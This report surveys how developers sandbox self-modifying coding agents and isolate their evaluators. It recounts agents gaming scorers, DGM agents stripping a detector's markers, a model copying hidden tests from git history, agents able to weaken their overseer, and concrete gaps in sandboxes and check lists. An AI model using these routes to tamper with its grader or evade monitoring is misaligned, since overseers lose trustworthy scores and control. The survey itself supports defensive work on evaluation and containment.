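# How developers contain and oversee self-modifying AI agents

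## What are self-modifying agent systems, and what could they interfere with?

A self-modifying agent system is software in which an AI agent rewrites its own code, tries the new version on a set of test problems, and uses the results to decide which versions to build on next. People choose the test problems and write the rules of the process, but the system can then run for days without anyone approving each change.

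The agent has two parts. One is a foundation model, a large pretrained model such as Claude or GPT that produces text and code. The other is the ordinary software around it, which consists of its prompts, the tools it can call, its memory, and the logic that determines what happens after each step. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the scaffold and notes that other writers call it an agent harness. A system can improve by retraining the model or by rewriting the scaffold, which the paper describes as typically faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives rewrite the scaffold and keep the model fixed.

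### From proofs to test scores

The idea is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. The program makes a change only after it proves mathematically that making the change now serves its goal better than leaving the code alone.

The demand for proof makes the idea impractical, because the program must skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove, which for a real coding agent is nearly all of them. A new tool for running tests, for example, might help the agent or confuse it, and nobody can derive which from axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the proof requirement and instead measures each modified agent on a coding benchmark.

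Most of the problems that safeguards have to handle come from judging rewrites by benchmark score instead of by proof. In Schmidhuber's design, only instructions that cannot add a false line can add to a proof. A benchmark score has no such protection, because it is a number that one ordinary program prints after running another, possibly on a machine where the agent can run commands. If a rewrite raises the score without making the agent any better, the loop still counts it as progress.

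### The Darwin Gödel Machine loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) comes from researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. It starts from one deliberately simple coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. DGM stores this agent and its working descendants in an archive.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. A fixed program outside the agent draws the parent at random, but with unequal odds. Write $\alpha_i$ for the share of benchmark tasks that agent $i$ solved, and $n_i$ for the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is

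$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is $w_i$ divided by the sum of all the weights. The left-hand factor favours high scorers and the right-hand factor favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05, so it is roughly ten times less likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two are about level. Agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw.

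Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent's failures, which makes DGM less self-referential than its name suggests. o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt at a task, the patch the parent produced, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It is instructed to pick one general improvement and write it up as a GitHub issue, the format programmers use to report bugs or request features. Zhang, Hu and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to an agent doing this step for itself. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time.

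The parent then receives that issue and a copy of its own code, which it edits much as it would edit any other project. The edited copy is the child. All of this happens inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

Testing the child is the expensive part. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real issues from open-source Python projects, in which hidden tests determine whether a fix works. Running 60 tasks cost about $350, so the researchers tested in stages. A child first attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two is tested on another 140 tasks.

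Finally, the child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores poorly. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of children met that standard. The best agent's ancestors included two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A process that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Under the same rule, a version with an unwanted change also stays available as a parent unless someone removes it.

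The main run, published in 2025, lasted 80 iterations, took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models are now old, but they stayed frozen throughout, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. The useful changes were mundane: viewing a file by line range, replacing a string without overwriting the file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

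Two control runs on SWE-bench show which parts of the loop matter. The best score was 39.0% when the original agent wrote every modification, and 23.0% when the process kept only the latest working version instead of an archive.

The improvement carried over to another benchmark and another model. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never seen during its evolution, against 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent that had only memorised answers or learned quirks of one test would be unlikely to keep its advantage on another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the run, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the starting agent.

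### What each design may edit

DGM is in the middle of a range of systems, with pipelines modelled on Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) at the more restricted end. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidate programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) explains how a language model then writes variants of some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator runs each variant within a fixed time limit and scores it, and the high scorers become the basis for the next round. In that paper's mathematical work, each evolved program was usually a search procedure with perhaps 100 seconds to find the best object it could, such as a dense packing of shapes.

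AlphaEvolve's loop is nearly the same as DGM's, but it revises a separate program rather than the agent itself. Finding a better packing algorithm, for example, does not make AlphaEvolve better at writing them. The model can also edit less, because markers in the program's text show which part it may change. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* distinguishes this mutable block from the "surrounding immutable boilerplate", and a setting controls whether the model sees the boilerplate at all. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system with the same markers. The system checks every proposed edit, rejects any that changes code outside the block, and asks the model for another.

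Such a check governs which lines the model may write, but not what those lines do when they run. If a block can contain arbitrary Python, it can contain code that opens files, and the markers will not protect the evaluator's files if that code can reach them. Errors in an evaluator could also affect physical hardware, since Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one circuit AlphaEvolve proposed went directly into the silicon of its next-generation AI chips.

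DGM lets agents revise their entire scaffold of prompts, tools and workflow. Parent selection, archive maintenance and the o1 diagnosis step stay fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* should be clearer about whether agents can also change the evaluator. Its safety discussion limits changes to the agent's own Python codebase, but its ethics statement gives the permitted scope as that codebase "and evaluation harnesses". Taken literally, the ethics statement would let agents edit the code that scores them. This is probably loose drafting, since nothing in the published algorithm has an agent rewriting its own grader.

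*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the procedure that proposes changes editable too. Its system combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, the location of earlier evaluation results, and the number of iterations left. No outside model writes an issue describing what to change.

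Over many iterations, these meta agents built tools for themselves, including a tracker that compares scores across generations and a memory file of notes on what had worked. The tools also helped on an unfamiliar task, grading Olympiad mathematics. Meta agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robot control improved a grader's median score from 0.0 to about 0.62 within 50 iterations, while the original meta agent's median was still 0.0 after the same number. The zeros somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the starting grader didn't produce answers in the required format and so scored zero regardless of how good its judgement was.

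An appendix to *Hyperagents* lists what the system can and cannot modify. It may change prompts, tools, output parsing, error handling, control flow, and memory and logging. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the foundation model or the number of iterations, and it can change parent selection only in one preliminary experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they fixed these parts partly for safety and to prevent evaluation gaming. They add that a future system might modify the outer loop and the evaluation protocols. Because an agent that can rewrite its own logging cannot supply trustworthy evidence about its conduct, a reviewer needs records that the agent does not control.

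### Four kinds of misbehaviour

The evaluator here means everything that produces the score: the grading code, the tests, the hidden answers and the logs it reads. An agent can get a false score in several ways, which call for different defences.

*Scorer gaming* means earning a high score through a loophole without altering the evaluator. For example, a program meant to sort lists could return its input unchanged and still pass if every test list were already in order. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments and give leaky checks as one cause. A condition such as positivity may have to hold everywhere, but a numerical check can only sample separate points, so a solution can violate the condition between them.

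*Evaluation tampering* means altering the evaluator, the inputs it reads or the records it leaves. An agent might edit the script that counts passed tests so that it reports that all of them passed. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a real case in which DGM agents removed the markers that a detector of faked tool use relied on. The DGM researchers call this *objective hacking*, their term for raising the measured score without solving the intended problem. The term also covers scorer gaming, so it is too broad for judging a particular safeguard.

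An *answer leak* is a fault in the set-up that leaves hidden tests or solutions where the agent can read them. For instance, a grading script might leave its answer key in a temporary folder, where the agent finds and copies it. The agent has altered nothing, and its solutions may be correct, but the score no longer measures its ability.

*Sandbox escape* means reaching files, machines or networks that the sandbox was meant to block. For example, an agent might discover that its container can send commands to the host computer, and start a program there. An escape may have nothing to do with the score, but it could also let the agent reach the evaluator.

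Successful cheating does more damage in an evolving population than in a single test, because descendants inherit the code that produced it. Under DGM's selection rule, an agent with a false score of 90% and no children has a selection weight of about 0.98, about twenty times that of an honest agent at 20%. An agent that faked a score of 100%, however, would never become a parent.

Developers report four main safeguards against these risks. *Sandboxing* limits what the agent's code can touch while it runs. *Evaluator isolation* prevents the agent from accessing the grading code and hidden answers. *Change records* preserve the lineage, the chain of edits from the first agent to any later version. In *review*, a person or program examines those edits and the accompanying logs.

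Sandboxing is the natural defence against escape, and isolating the evaluator is the natural defence against tampering and leaks. Scorer gaming can get past both because the agent does not touch anything off limits. Catching it requires either a reviewer who notices the trick or a private split, which is test data or a score that no agent can see. *Hyperagents* used held-out test tasks of this kind for its final evaluation, but its safety discussion acknowledges that they do not stop agents from gaming the training score before then.

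## How do developers sandbox these agents?

A self-modifying agent runs code that no person has read. In the public release of DGM, Zhang and colleagues warn that this code is very unlikely to be malicious but "may still behave destructively", because the model may lack ability or be imperfectly aligned. The agent could delete the wrong folder by mistake or fill up the disk. Developers usually run the code in a container as a precaution.

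### What a container shares with its host

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the host computer's operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. Programs inside it have their own set of files and cannot inspect or stop programs outside. If an agent inside deletes every file it can find, it damages only the container.

The container still runs on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and devices. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a kernel bug is a more direct way out of a container than out of a virtual machine. The container also shares the host's memory. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent that lost two runs because the host ran short of memory and killed the session before it had saved anything.

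Calling a container "sandboxed" leaves most of its configuration unspecified. Whoever starts the container can connect it to the internet, give it a password, or mount a folder from the host's disk inside it. Code in the container can then affect the outside world without having to escape. herdctl's *Docker Configuration*, the manual of a small tool for running agents in containers, rates mounted host folders as a critical risk and host networking, where the container uses the host's own network connection, as a high risk.

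Network access is risky because an agent can both send data out and take in harmful content. Anthropic warns in its guide to deploying agents that files and web pages can influence an agent's behaviour, a problem known as prompt injection. Credentials make a connection more dangerous. An agent can do little with a stolen key offline, but with a connection it can spend the owner's money or post the key elsewhere.

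### How does the agent reach its model?

The foundation models in these systems run on their providers' servers, so an agent needs a network connection and an API key to call one. The key is a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to bill. If the scaffold runs in the container and calls the model directly, the container must have both the connection and the key. In a self-modifying system, the agent may be free to rewrite the code that handles the key.

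The public code of Hyperagents appears to run agents in containers with host networking "so the agent inside can reach LLM API endpoints", according to automatically generated documentation hosted on Mintlify. The documentation's set-up instructions have the user save API keys in a file called `.env` at the top of the repository, and the container mounts that same folder with write permission. If the documentation is right, an agent could read the keys and send them anywhere the host can reach. The documentation advises users to list the file in `.gitignore`, but this only stops git, the version-control program, from including the file in the project's history and doesn't hide it from the container.

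The writable folder creates a second problem because an agent could leave files on the host's disk for a later generation to find. After each generation, the program restores the folder with `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd`, but with these options the commands don't remove files that the project tells git to ignore.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues describe a tighter arrangement than the documentation does, with Docker containers that have a restricted workspace and "no general external network access". Both accounts could be true if Meta, where the lead authors did the work, restricted network access on the machines themselves. The description of the agent's shell tool fits that explanation, since it includes a notice to the model that it has no internet access but can install packages from a mirror. The code may also have changed, because the documentation dates from about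 April 2026 and the current version of the paper from November. But anyone who ran the documented code on an ordinary computer would not get the restriction described in the paper, and the notice to the model would not block a connection.

The evidence for DGM is less direct. Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in sandboxes with "limited network access" and called the models through their providers' APIs. The public instructions cover adding OpenAI and Anthropic keys to the host's shell settings, but not whether the program passes those keys into the containers. It probably does, since the agent's own code runs inside them and calls the model. The researchers also promised to remove API keys from the logs they released, which would be essential if agents could print the keys but is sensible in any project.

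Ganesan's Infinity Machine lets the agent run any shell command, but in containers that hold no credentials and have the network off by default. The agent therefore can't find a key to steal, and nothing inside the containers can call a model. Ganesan does not say where the model calls happen, but they must happen outside, with the model's commands going into the container and the results coming back.

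Agents that have to call a model themselves can do so without holding the API key. In Docker's sandbox product for coding agents, a proxy adds the key to requests bound for Anthropic's servers. However, the agent can still send traffic out of the sandbox.

### Who isolates AlphaEvolve's programs?

The programs that AlphaEvolve evolves usually don't need to call a model. In the Google Cloud reference, the customer's own software, called a runner, collects each program from Google's service, executes it and sends back a score. The customer operates the evaluator and is therefore responsible for isolating it.

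Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends checking each program for syntax errors and security violations before running it. A program that fails is never run and gets a penalty score, such as minus one trillion. The evaluator runs the other programs "within an isolated environment", tests whether they are correct, and only then measures how well they perform. The AlphaEvolve service receives only scores and short text comments, so Google can't tell from them whether the customer followed the advice.

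The runner needs a network connection and Google Cloud credentials, but the program it tests usually needs neither. A customer can run the program in a separate container with no network. If the program instead runs alongside the runner, it may be able to read the runner's credentials and the token that the service requires with each score, and could in principle submit its own score.

Users of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve) also run the software on machines they choose, so the isolation depends heavily on how they set up those machines.

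### What do the developers report?

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which resembles DGM but always uses the best agent so far as the next parent. SICA raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. It can run shell commands, but the paper's methods and experiments sections don't specify any container, network or credential settings.

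In the table, "not reported" means that the developers' description leaves the setting out. They may still have had one.

| System | Isolation unit | Network | File system | Credentials | Time and spending limits | Limits on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Sandbox; the public code requires Docker | "Limited" | Agents cannot modify the host | Not reported | Strict time limits, lengths not reported; spending cap not reported | The agent's own Python code, though the ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses" |
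| Hyperagents, as the paper describes it | Docker container | No general external access | Restricted workspace | Not reported | Time, memory and compute limits, values not reported | Task agent and meta agent, but not the evaluator, task data or model |
| Hyperagents, as Mintlify documents the code | New Docker container for each generation | The host's own connection | Host's copy of the repository, writable | Key file in the mounted folder | 6 hours to modify an agent, 5 hours to evaluate it | Whole repository writable, then restored with git |
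| SICA | Not reported in methods | Not reported in methods | Not reported in methods | Not reported in methods | 300 seconds per problem; $10 cost cap per problem | The agent's full codebase, including its overseer |
| AlphaEvolve service | Customer's choice; Google advises isolation | Customer's choice | Customer's choice | Runner needs Google Cloud access | 24 hours by default, 7 days at most; 100 programs by default | Marked blocks of the program |
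| Infinity Machine | Fresh Docker container or cloud sandbox | Off by default; on for scouting and auditing | Read-only root | None mounted | About an hour and $4 per run by default | Prompts, tools and other editable files, at most 12 per change |

DGM's ethics statement describes isolated sandboxes with strict resource and time limits, limited network access, and no ability to modify the host. The paper's safety section is more cautious about the host, describing sandboxes as "limiting" what agents can do to it. Neither passage specifies which addresses an agent could contact or how long it could run.

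According to Ganesan, every agent and every scoring program gets a fresh container or a sandbox from Modal, a cloud-computing company. The root file system and data folders are read-only, so an agent cannot alter the system's own files or the data. Someone with access to the set-up could test this description by opening a shell in a container and checking whether attempts to write to a system folder or contact a website fail.

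Few outsiders will have that access, however. Ganesan has released results, agents' notebooks and verification code for the published discoveries, but the data statement does not list the software that creates the containers. DGM, by contrast, describes its sandbox vaguely but has public code. Neither paper reports an outside test of its sandbox.

The Infinity Machine makes an exception to its network rule in autonomous mode, where two agents have internet access so that they can read the literature. A "scout" agent chooses a research problem and writes the program that will grade solutions, and the other agent audits that choice. In the first autonomous run, on a problem in coding theory, the scout took 215 as the best known result, but the auditor found a public solution of 223 online. Without that check, the system would have reported a rediscovery as a new record.

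The exception also means that the agents writing and checking the grader are exposed to arbitrary web pages. A misleading page could therefore affect the score, even though the later search for solutions runs offline.

### Time, spending and scope limits

Self-modification can be expensive even when nothing goes wrong. SICA's 15 iterations cost about $7,000 in API fees, and DGM's main run cost roughly three times that. Time limits stop an agent that hangs, but an agent that keeps working on the wrong thing can spend a lot before it reaches the limit.

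Ganesan added the $4 cap after one agent ran for 40 minutes, read 2.1 million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) and cost $7.15. That run brought its session's total to $13.88, over a $10 budget. The system now checks an agent's spending before every model call and ends the run if the spending has reached the cap, so an agent can still exceed the cap by the price of one call. Five of the 104 recorded runs in the first fourteen research campaigns hit the cap.

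It covers only model usage. In one campaign, agents designed small language models, and a separate program trained each design on a rented GPU. Model calls cost $9.47, while the GPU cost at least about $25. A spending limit on the cloud account eventually stopped the session.

SICA makes cost part of the score. With $p_{\text{score}}$ as the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $p_{\text{cost}}$ in dollars and $p_{\text{time}}$ in seconds, the utility of an attempt is

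$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right)$$

Robeyns and colleagues cancel an agent after 300 seconds and halve its utility. They also describe a cap of $10 per problem, but in the utility formula this only limits the penalty, so an attempt that costs $50 scores no worse than one that costs $10. The paper does not describe a mechanism that stops an agent once it has spent $10.

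Under the formula, an agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, gets a utility of 0.5, almost the same as an agent that solves the problem for $10 in just under 300 seconds. Rewarding low cost encourages cheaper agents, but it also creates another way to score well without doing the task.

AlphaEvolve's limits apply to the whole search. A customer can request up to 100,000 programs, with at most 30 in progress at once. The customer's evaluator must set each program's time limit. The Hyperagents paper reports memory and compute limits, but in Mintlify's *docker utils*, the function that starts a container has no setting for either. The limits may be set elsewhere, and Mintlify separately advises users to set their own.

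Developers also vary in how firmly they enforce scope limits, which define what an agent may change. The Infinity Machine divides its code into an editable part and a fixed core. Before testing a self-modification, the core checks which files have changed and rejects the edit if any core file differs by even one byte. The agent cannot override that check because the program that performs it is outside the editable part.

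SICA's overseer is a language model that reviews the agent's activity every 30 seconds by default and can message or cancel the agent. Robeyns and colleagues gave it to the first agent mainly to keep long runs on task. They let the agent modify the overseer along with everything else, so a later version of the agent could weaken or remove it.

Credentials that grant more access than an agent needs can also undermine a scope limit. Hyperagents keeps the foundation model fixed, but its agents may rewrite how they call the model, and the key file described in its documentation can hold keys for several providers. An agent with those keys could raise its score by switching to a stronger model, unless a separate check prevented it.

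### What the sandbox leaves exposed

A well-configured sandbox protects the host's files, the owner's accounts and the rest of the network, but not a score computed from things inside the sandbox. In the Hyperagents code that Mintlify documents, the meta agent edits the repository, and then the evaluation program runs in the same container. If the agent alters a file that the evaluation program reads, or leaves a process running that will alter it later, it may change the score without leaving the sandbox, because the container allows it to write there. Preventing such tampering requires separating the grader from the agent.

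Deleting the container afterwards doesn't help either, because the program has already copied the scores and the agent's code changes to the host. To build a descendant of that agent, the program starts a clean container and applies the same changes again.

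## How is the evaluator kept out of the agent's reach?

A developer has to enforce four restrictions to stop an agent from interfering with its own score, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

1. The agent cannot edit the grading code. If it can, it could replace the grader with a line that prints a perfect score. Hiding the answers would not help, because the altered grader would never check them.
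2. The agent cannot read the hidden answers. Making a folder read-only protects the grader from edits, but an agent that can open the answer key inside can still copy it.
3. The agent cannot alter the inputs and logs that the grader reads. Suppose a grader counts the lines marked "passed" in a log that the agent's own code writes. The agent can add those lines itself without opening the grader or the answers. The DGM agents that removed a detector's markers did something similar.
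4. The agent cannot see the score that finally counts. An agent that gets a score after every attempt can keep adjusting its solution to suit those particular tests, and may end up with one that fails on anything else.

Hiding the final score is also not enough on its own, because an agent that has edited the grader can raise the score without seeing it.

### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

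Ganesan's Infinity Machine tries to enforce all four. Its fixed core, called the kernel but unrelated to an operating system's kernel, holds the scoring programs, the hidden data, the archive, the budget and the code that accepts or rejects self-modifications. The editable part, the genome, holds prompts, tools, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the instructions for the meta agent that proposes changes. Anything that might reasonably need improving goes in the genome, unless editing it would let the agent change its own grade.

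While an agent works on a problem, its container holds only the genome and the public part of the task. When the agent finishes, the kernel takes its solution and scores it in a second container. The kernel also keeps its own record of the agent's commands, so an agent gains nothing by printing a false score or falsely claiming to have run a test.

The arrangement is strongest when the solution is plain data, such as a list of numbers. If the solution is a program, the scorer has to run it, and the program may be able to reach the scorer's files from inside the second container. In one of Ganesan's tasks, the scorer had to run the agent's code to train a small language model.

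Self-modifications have to pass a separate gate. The meta agent submits one edit, along with a statement of the weakness it found and the improvement it expects. The kernel first checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. These file checks do not cover what an edited tool does when it runs. The safeguard at that stage is that the agent's container has no copy of the kernel.

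An edit that passes is graded on three "held-in" tasks, such as writing a parser for spreadsheet files, and two held-out ones. The kernel accepts the edit only if neither group's score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's.

Only one change has gone through this grading. It added four lessons to the playbook and scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, against 0.927 for the existing version. Both versions scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The kernel rejected the change because the new version cost 2.02 times as much. This is some evidence that the cost limit works, but little evidence that the grader is protected, since the change did not target the grader. The held-out tasks are also too easy to be very informative, because they can't show improvement over an existing version that already has a perfect score, only harm.

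In the system's autonomous mode, an agent writes the grading program, so locking it may protect code that was wrong from the start. Three automatic checks replace human approval. The kernel runs the program on cases with known outcomes, and a second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the program accepts. After the search, another agent checks the result with its own program, without seeing the original. In three runs, the second agent produced 18 to 24 invalid solutions per audit, and the grading programs rejected every one.

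The checks still missed a basic error. In one run, agents searched for a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input. The goal was to use fewer comparisons than the record of 180. The agent that wrote the scoring range reversed its endpoints, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a network with 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks tested whether the scoring program accepted valid networks, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the error did not change the outcome.

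### What can a private split catch?

Ganesan took the private split from AIDE², a system that the company Weco AI built to improve a research agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on a task, such as training a model to predict something, and sees a public score for each attempt. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on data the agent has not seen. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the research agent's grade,

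$$G=\frac{p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_T}{T}$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_T$ are the private scores of the solutions that the agent submitted for the $T$ tasks. If a rewrite only makes the agent better at fitting the public score, $G$ should not rise.

The grade is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent reads the grades of earlier versions before it proposes the next, so it can indirectly fit its rewrites to the private data. It proposed 99 rewrites in an eight-day run. The system accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Some of that rise may be luck, because the grades are noisy and the highest of many noisy grades tends to be an overestimate.

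Srikanth and colleagues accept that the private grade cannot establish a general improvement, so they tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that they had not used for selection. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, and it matched or beat an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. These results are much better evidence of general improvement than the rise in $G$.

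They also measured how often the agents gamed a score. In 38 test cases, an agent had to speed up a piece of GPU code and could see only how fast that piece ran in isolation. The researchers then ran the code in a real training program to measure how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the starting agent gamed the score in 55% of cases (about 21) and the final agent in 32% (about 12). The drop is encouraging, but the result does not show which rewrites caused it, so the private split may not be the reason. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* makes the same kind of comparison across thousands of agent runs, between the score agents could see and their performance on held-out tasks.

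One accepted change affected the evaluation. A held-out scoring script had a fault that made it crash on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the evolved agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring about this change but less so about the isolation, because code written by the loop altered a held-out score, and a harmful change might have been able to do the same.

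A private split usually applies the same scoring rule to different data. It can catch a solution that works only on the data the agent saw, but not one that exploits a loophole in the rule, because the loophole raises the score on both sets of data.

In the Infinity Machine's search for planets, for example, agents looked for dips in the brightness of stars, and later observations served as the hidden data. The first scoring program accepted "dips" of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, the public score of the same list of claims fell from 94.5 to 30.5, and its hidden score fell from 77.5 to 21.75. The hidden score had been about as inflated as the public one. Ganesan credits both the hidden data and tests of the scoring program on known planets and fake signals with keeping the results trustworthy, but these figures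 suggest that the tests contributed more.

Some tasks have no hidden data. In one, agents had to design the smallest possible neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. In two and a half minutes, an agent cut its network's parameter count from five to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. For tasks like this, the Infinity Machine's "private" score comes from running the same scorer a second time, so it would have produced the same wrong count, and Ganesan had to write a stricter counter.

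### Google's checks for AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's customers run their own evaluators, so Google helps isolate them mostly by giving advice. It recommends an evaluator that puts each program through three gates, called validation, verification and evaluation. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* tells customers to calculate the score with ordinary code instead of asking a language model for it. It also recommends testing on separate validation data when AlphaEvolve is tuning a machine-learning pipeline or an agent's scaffold.

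Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* adds five checks:

- Reject any program that uses certain Python features, namely `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable block has not changed.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably hard-coded the answer.
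- Put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see.

The evaluator can make the first check without running the program, by parsing its code and searching for the names of forbidden features. These features could let a program inspect the code that is grading it, change that code's behaviour, or run commands on the machine. But the list omits `open`, Python's standard function for reading and writing files, so a program could still read an answer key stored in the same container. A list of permitted operations would be safer, and keeping anything worth reading out of the container would be safer still.

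The other checks have similar limits. Running a program twice exposes reliance on chance but not memorised answers, which give the same output both times. The timing check is meant to catch memorised answers, but a program can pass it by doing pointless arithmetic first. Keeping the scoring file out of the model's prompt does not stop the model's program from opening it.

Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that the same program always gets the same score. This removes lucky scores, but it can give every candidate identical test cases, and a search over thousands of candidates may overfit to them. In the same guidance, Google Cloud tells customers to validate the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment, which would expose such overfitting.

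Partial credit creates a different problem. Google Cloud suggests reporting the share of correctness tests that a program passes, so that the search can distinguish a nearly correct program from one that is far from correct. It recommends treating even hard constraints as penalties that shrink as the program gets closer to meeting them. But if a customer subtracts the penalty from the performance score, a program that breaks a rule may outscore one that follows it. For example, if a violation adds 8 points of performance and incurs a 5-point penalty, the invalid program ends up 3 points ahead. Google recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, stating explicitly in the problem description that such solutions are invalid.

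The Infinity Machine ran into this problem while searching for a quantum error-correcting code. The existing code had size 24, and nobody knew whether one of size 25 existed. Ganesan's scorer gave partial credit for near misses, so a failed attempt at 25 scored 0.8127 while the valid code of size 24 scored 0.80. An agent submitted the failed attempt. Ganesan then restricted partial credit to candidates much closer to being valid.

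Hidden answers can also leak through the evaluator's feedback. Google Cloud describes an evaluator that returns logs and details of failures, which go into the model's later prompts. A log line such as "expected 42, got 41" therefore gives the model a hidden answer without the model opening any file. A customer who wants the answers to stay hidden has to remove them from the logs as well.

### Evo-Bench scores the final version once

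*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how well language models can improve an agent's scaffold. The model under test, called the evolver, edits a scaffold that a second model uses to carry out tasks such as web research and office work. The evolver works through a different scaffold, which stays fixed, and the second model does its tasks in a separate sandbox.

After each revision, the evolver can ask for a score on 160 visible tasks. It also gets each task's result, a record of what the second model did, and diagnostic feedback. When the evolver's budget runs out, the benchmark freezes the scaffold and tests it on 448 other tasks, so the evolver cannot fit its work to the final score. This use of hidden data is stricter than in AIDE², where the outer agent sees the private grade after every attempt.

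The best evolvers ranked differently on the visible and hidden tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 51.4 to 50.1 on the visible tasks but trailed it by 45.8 to 46.3 on the hidden ones. These differences are small, and the visible and hidden scores are not quite comparable, because the visible score averages the best score so far over the whole run, while the hidden score covers only the final version. Both models clearly improved on the starting scaffold, which scored 29.7 on the hidden tasks.

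Grading is the weaker part of the design. All five benchmarks that supply the tasks use a language model as judge, and only one also uses fixed rules. A judge can reward confident wording or tidy formatting as well as correct answers. An evolver that sees the judge's scores could therefore develop a scaffold that raises scores without making answers more correct, even if it has no intent to cheat. The hidden tasks would not reveal this, because the same kinds of judges score them.

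### Hidden answers in the repository's history

The published code of Hyperagents and DGM contained an answer leak. Roesner and Kohno (2026) came across it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* while studying whether a malicious benchmark could teach self-modifying agents to write insecure code.

Both systems can use coding tasks in the style of the Polyglot benchmark. For each task, the agent's container receives a git repository, a folder that keeps its version history. The set-up code reset this folder to a version with only the task description and an unfinished program. The hidden tests and the reference solution were in a later version, which the reset did not delete, so an agent could recover the tests and solution with ordinary git commands.

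Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in some of Roesner and Kohno's preliminary runs. The answers were already in its working folder, so it did not have to edit the grader, forge a log or leave the sandbox. Roesner and Kohno removed the leak from their copies of both systems and reported it to the Hyperagents team, who confirmed the problem and the proposed fix, which was to strip the history from the container.

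In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues write that on Polyglot "the agent never sees ground-truth test results". They are explaining how their setup differs from the public leaderboard, which lets an agent see the results of the real tests once and then try again. DGM's agents got no such second attempt, so the sentence may accurately describe the procedure. But a reader would reasonably take it to mean that the agents could not reach the tests, although in the published code they could.

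Nobody has established whether the leak affected DGM's results. Roesner and Kohno say that o3-mini, the older model that DGM's agents used in the Polyglot evaluation, may not have exploited it. Of the models they tested, only Sonnet 4.5 did. DGM's best Polyglot score was 30.7%, whereas an agent that routinely copied the reference solutions should have solved nearly every task. Routine copying therefore looks unlikely, but occasional copying could still explain part of the rise from 14.2%. The reported leak concerns Polyglot-style tasks, so it gives no direct reason to doubt the separate SWE-bench result.

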